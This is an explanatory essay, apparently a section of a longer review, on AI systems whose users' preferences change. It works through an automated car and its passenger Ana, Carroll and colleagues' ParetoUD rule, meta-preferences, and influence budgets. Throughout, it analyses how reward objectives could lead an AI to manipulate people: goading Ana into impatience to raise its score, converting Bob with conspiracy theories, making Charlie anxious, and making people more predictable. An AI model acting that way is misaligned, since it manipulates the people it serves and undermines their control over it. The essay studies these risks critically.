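| Ana on arrival | 1.1 | **1.4** | 1.1 |

Under initial reward, the car stays behind the tractor however much she protests. Under myopic reward, it overtakes as soon as she is in a hurry. Under real-time reward, it also overtakes at that moment if it ignores how its driving will affect her later.

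Under final reward, the car waits for the next straight. But it also has an incentive to influence what Ana prefers at the end of the trip. If it could keep her fully hurried until then, she would look back on an immediate overtake as worth 2.9, more than the 1.4 the car can get otherwise.

Suppose that doing nothing means following the tractor, and that this would have made her hurried by the fifth minute. Under the natural shifts objective, the car overtakes at the fifth minute, even if the music it chose has kept her calm. Under the constrained objective, the car is not allowed to overtake at all if passing the tractor would calm her sooner than staying behind it.

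Over a longer stretch, real-time reward can reward the car for changing Ana's preferences. She scores every manoeuvre higher when hurried than when calm, even staying behind. Suppose oncoming traffic makes overtaking impossible for ten minutes, and the car collects one score a minute. It earns 3 if she is calm and 19 if she is hurried. The car could therefore increase its reward by making her impatient, perhaps by displaying the minutes she has lost, without getting her home any sooner.

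Her choices don't support this, because they depend only on the differences between rewards within each mode. If 2 were subtracted from all three of hurried Ana's scores, the model would predict the same choices, but staying behind would now be worth −0.1 to her. The car would then get more reward by keeping her calm. Real-time reward therefore depends on how rewards compare between modes, which the car cannot learn from her answers to comparison queries.

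Carroll and colleagues give an example in which this comparison overrides what both versions of the person want. Both prefer inaction to influence by 5 points, but the influenced version scores everything 20 points higher, so a machine that maximises real-time reward influences the person at every step except the last.

A real car would more likely count pedal corrections than add up rewards. As Feng warned, it could then score well with an occupant who has given up correcting it.

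### Better than doing nothing

ParetoUD avoids comparing scores between versions of a person. Its name combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability". A plan is unambiguously desirable if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as permanent inaction. The machine must choose an unambiguously desirable plan that it cannot improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another.

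This rule still allows some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. As a cook, Taylor would prefer cooking, and as a teacher, teaching, but both future Taylors and the present one agree that staying undecided is worst. The machine may therefore encourage either career. People who worry about manipulation have a good reason to like this rule, because no version of them would consider themselves worse off than if the machine had never acted.

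If inaction means staying behind the tractor, Ana's car must not overtake on the next straight, because calm Ana would score overtaking at 0.2 and staying at 0.3, even though hurried Ana would gain 0.7 from overtaking. If the road had a climbing lane where the car could pass with speed 0.7 and closeness 0.1, the three versions of Ana would score passing there at 0.9, 3.7 and 2.3. All three would prefer it to every other option, so the car would have to take it.

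In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. They argue that a safe rule becomes trivial unless somebody decides which changes in preferences are good. Carroll and colleagues accept much of this, since inaction is the only plan that passes the rule for Bob and Diana. They suggest that designers should ask whether to build the system at all if no action passes. But Taylor's case and the climbing lane show that the rule isn't always trivial. It fails mainly when versions of a person disagree, which is also when a car would most need guidance.

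It is also unclear what inaction means for a car, since a car travelling behind a tractor can't do nothing. The designer has to choose what counts as inaction. The baseline could be staying in lane, or it could be Ana driving herself, in which case she would overtake through the tight gap as soon as she was hurried. With Ana's driving as the baseline, the car isn't allowed to stay behind the tractor or wait for the straight, because hurried Ana would score either option below 2.9. The rule that forbade the risky overtake would then require it.

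Other proposals allow one version of a person to lose a little so that another can gain. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a survey from August 2026, treats changing preferences as one of the field's open challenges and describes a framework by Klassen and colleagues (2024) that judges each party's satisfaction over a whole course of events instead of one output at a time. If calm Ana and hurried Ana counted as two parties, the car could let hurried Ana have one overtake and then drive gently for the rest of the trip. The designer would still have to decide how much each party counts and make sure that the car did not gain by making Ana calm or hurried.

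### Preferences about one's own changes

ParetoUD can also allow influence that people might object to. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the machine can help him reach two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. ParetoUD allows this, and Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess.

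In the model, Charlie can express how he is willing to be changed only indirectly, by scoring the machine's actions. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions also score the change from one reward function to another. These scores would express meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, Ana may accept becoming impatient when she is late but object to a car that goads her into it. She ends up in the same mode with the same weights either way, so comparison queries about manoeuvres could not reveal the difference.

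Adding a penalty would not protect a person from unwanted influence. Suppose Bob adds an extra penalty of 700 for being converted by the recommender. Over H steps, always showing him conspiracy theories then scores 100H − 900, compared with 10H for doing nothing, so influencing him still scores higher when H is 11 or more. If Bob made the penalty grow with H, the converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this escalation would never end. A meta-preference therefore protects a person better as a limit on which plans the machine may consider.

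Meta-preferences can change too. George (2001), an economist whom Carroll and colleagues cite, argues that this usually doesn't matter, because most changes affect only what people want and not what they want to want. For example, hurried Ana may well agree with calm Ana that the car should not goad her, even though they disagree about overtaking. When both kinds of preference change, George thinks we can still judge welfare as long as they don't change in step.

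Philosophers have proposed similar tests for nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. Paul and Sunstein (2019) ask whether people consider themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew (2022) replies that a nudge could pass this test by manipulating people's preferences, and proposes requiring their approval both before and after. A car could apply the stricter test by asking Ana, once at home and once behind a tractor, how it should treat instructions she gives in a hurry. If her answers agree, the car has a rule that she accepts in both situations. If they differ, the car still has to choose which answer to follow.

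### Robots that change what they are learning

Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, argue that robots which adapt to people pose a greater risk than a screen-based recommender like Bob's. A robot that adapts to someone's preferences changes how they behave, and because people form their preferences partly from their own behaviour, the robot also changes the preferences it is trying to learn. Franklin and Ashton cite evidence that physical robots affect people more than screens do, including a study in which people followed healthcare instructions from a robot more readily than from a tablet. They also worry that a robot could serve its own objective by making people more predictable. SILI's stability reward gives a robot a similar incentive, although it applies to a partner's strategy, not their tastes.

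The article is a short position paper without an experiment, and its conclusion that any behaviour change caused by a robot leads to new preferences is too strong. Many of the people who followed Nikolaidis and colleagues' robots seem to have complied without coming to prefer the robot's way. Kanwal and Tran cite research suggesting that choosing something changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were weak or uncertain beforehand. Someone taking their first trips in an automated car would then be easier to influence than someone who has had firm views on overtaking for twenty years.

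Even asking people about their preferences gives the asker a chance to change their answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests ways to do this deliberately. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour.) The researchers taught participants a reward function, then trained some to compare stretches of behaviour by the reward collected and others by regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. They wanted people's answers to fit the formula that the learning algorithm assumes. One experiment tested whether training in one setting affected answers in another. Since the researchers had fixed the reward function in advance, these experiments concern how people express preferences more than what they want. With a real driver, the reward function would be unknown, so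 researchers could not use it to check that the training had changed the driver's answers without changing what the driver wants.

People can also influence the machine. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) presents a theoretical model of users who decide sensibly whether to start something but impulsively how long to continue. In one example, a listener wants calm music while working but is easily distracted by a favourite singer. Suppose the singer holds their attention for 40 minutes and calm music for 20. An algorithm that maximises listening time will keep offering the singer's music unless the listener rejects it more than half the time.

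With each refusal, a user gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that only users who look far enough ahead find this worthwhile, while the others end up serving the algorithm's objective. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disapproval, greatly reduces how far ahead they must look. A button in a car could serve the same purpose and would be less ambiguous than the brake pedal. But in Shirali's model a user's interests stay fixed within a session, so it does not cover Ana, whose priorities change halfway through a trip.

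### Measuring and limiting influence

Kanwal and Tran would not leave this work to the user. They treat some influence as unavoidable and want designers to measure and limit it. In their proposal, a machine tries to improve a person's well-being subject to five conditions:

- It should not increase conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
- The person should endorse the course of events when looking back from the end.
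- The machine's influence on their preferences should stay within set limits.
- The factual beliefs behind their preferences should not become less accurate.
- When the machine is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

Asking for the person's approval at the end has the same weakness as final reward, because the converted Bob would give it. The limits on influence would have to prevent his conversion. Kanwal and Tran define the machine's influence at time t as

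Δ(t) = distance between the person's expected preferences with the machine and under a baseline

They then require the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period to stay below a budget B, and each Δ(t) to stay below a maximum δ. The baseline can be something other than inaction, such as a human tutor for a teaching system.

Suppose Ana's calm weight on speed would have stayed at 2, but the car's driving raises it to 2.5 on the first trip, and it stays there. Δ is then 0.5 on every trip, so a car with a budget of 10 reaches its limit after 20 trips, although it has caused no further change since the first. Given enough trips, any lasting influence will exceed any fixed budget, even if Ana is glad of it.

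Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits only the distance from the baseline. If δ is 1, the car may push Ana's weight from 2 to 3 in a single trip, but may not let it rise slowly to 3.1 over five years. To limit the speed of change, the formula would have to cap how much the gap grows from one trip to the next. Comparing expected preferences can also hide the car's influence. If a car is equally likely to make someone more impatient or less impatient by the same amount, their expected weight on speed doesn't change, so Δ is zero.

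These problems seem fixable. Choosing the baseline and the size of the limits is harder, and Kanwal and Tran leave both decisions open. They acknowledge that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when someone is already on a harmful course, as with addiction. They have not yet tested the proposal on people.

A test would also have to distinguish influence from ordinary inconsistency. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people in *Moral Change or Noise?* to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their own usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the choice was difficult.

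A static model with noisy choices can explain answers like these, but not another result from Keswani and colleagues. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and these models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a machine should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither. They argue that the answer depends on why the preference changed, and that a machine should ignore a change caused by tiredness but might follow one that came from further reflection.

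No machine was trying to change these people's minds, so a car that compared Ana's answers before and after a month of brisk trips would probably find some differences even if its driving had no effect on her. To estimate the driving's influence, researchers would need to assign similar people at random to brisk or gentle trips and compare how much their answers changed. This would show the average effect of brisk driving, but not whether Ana would have changed her mind anyway.
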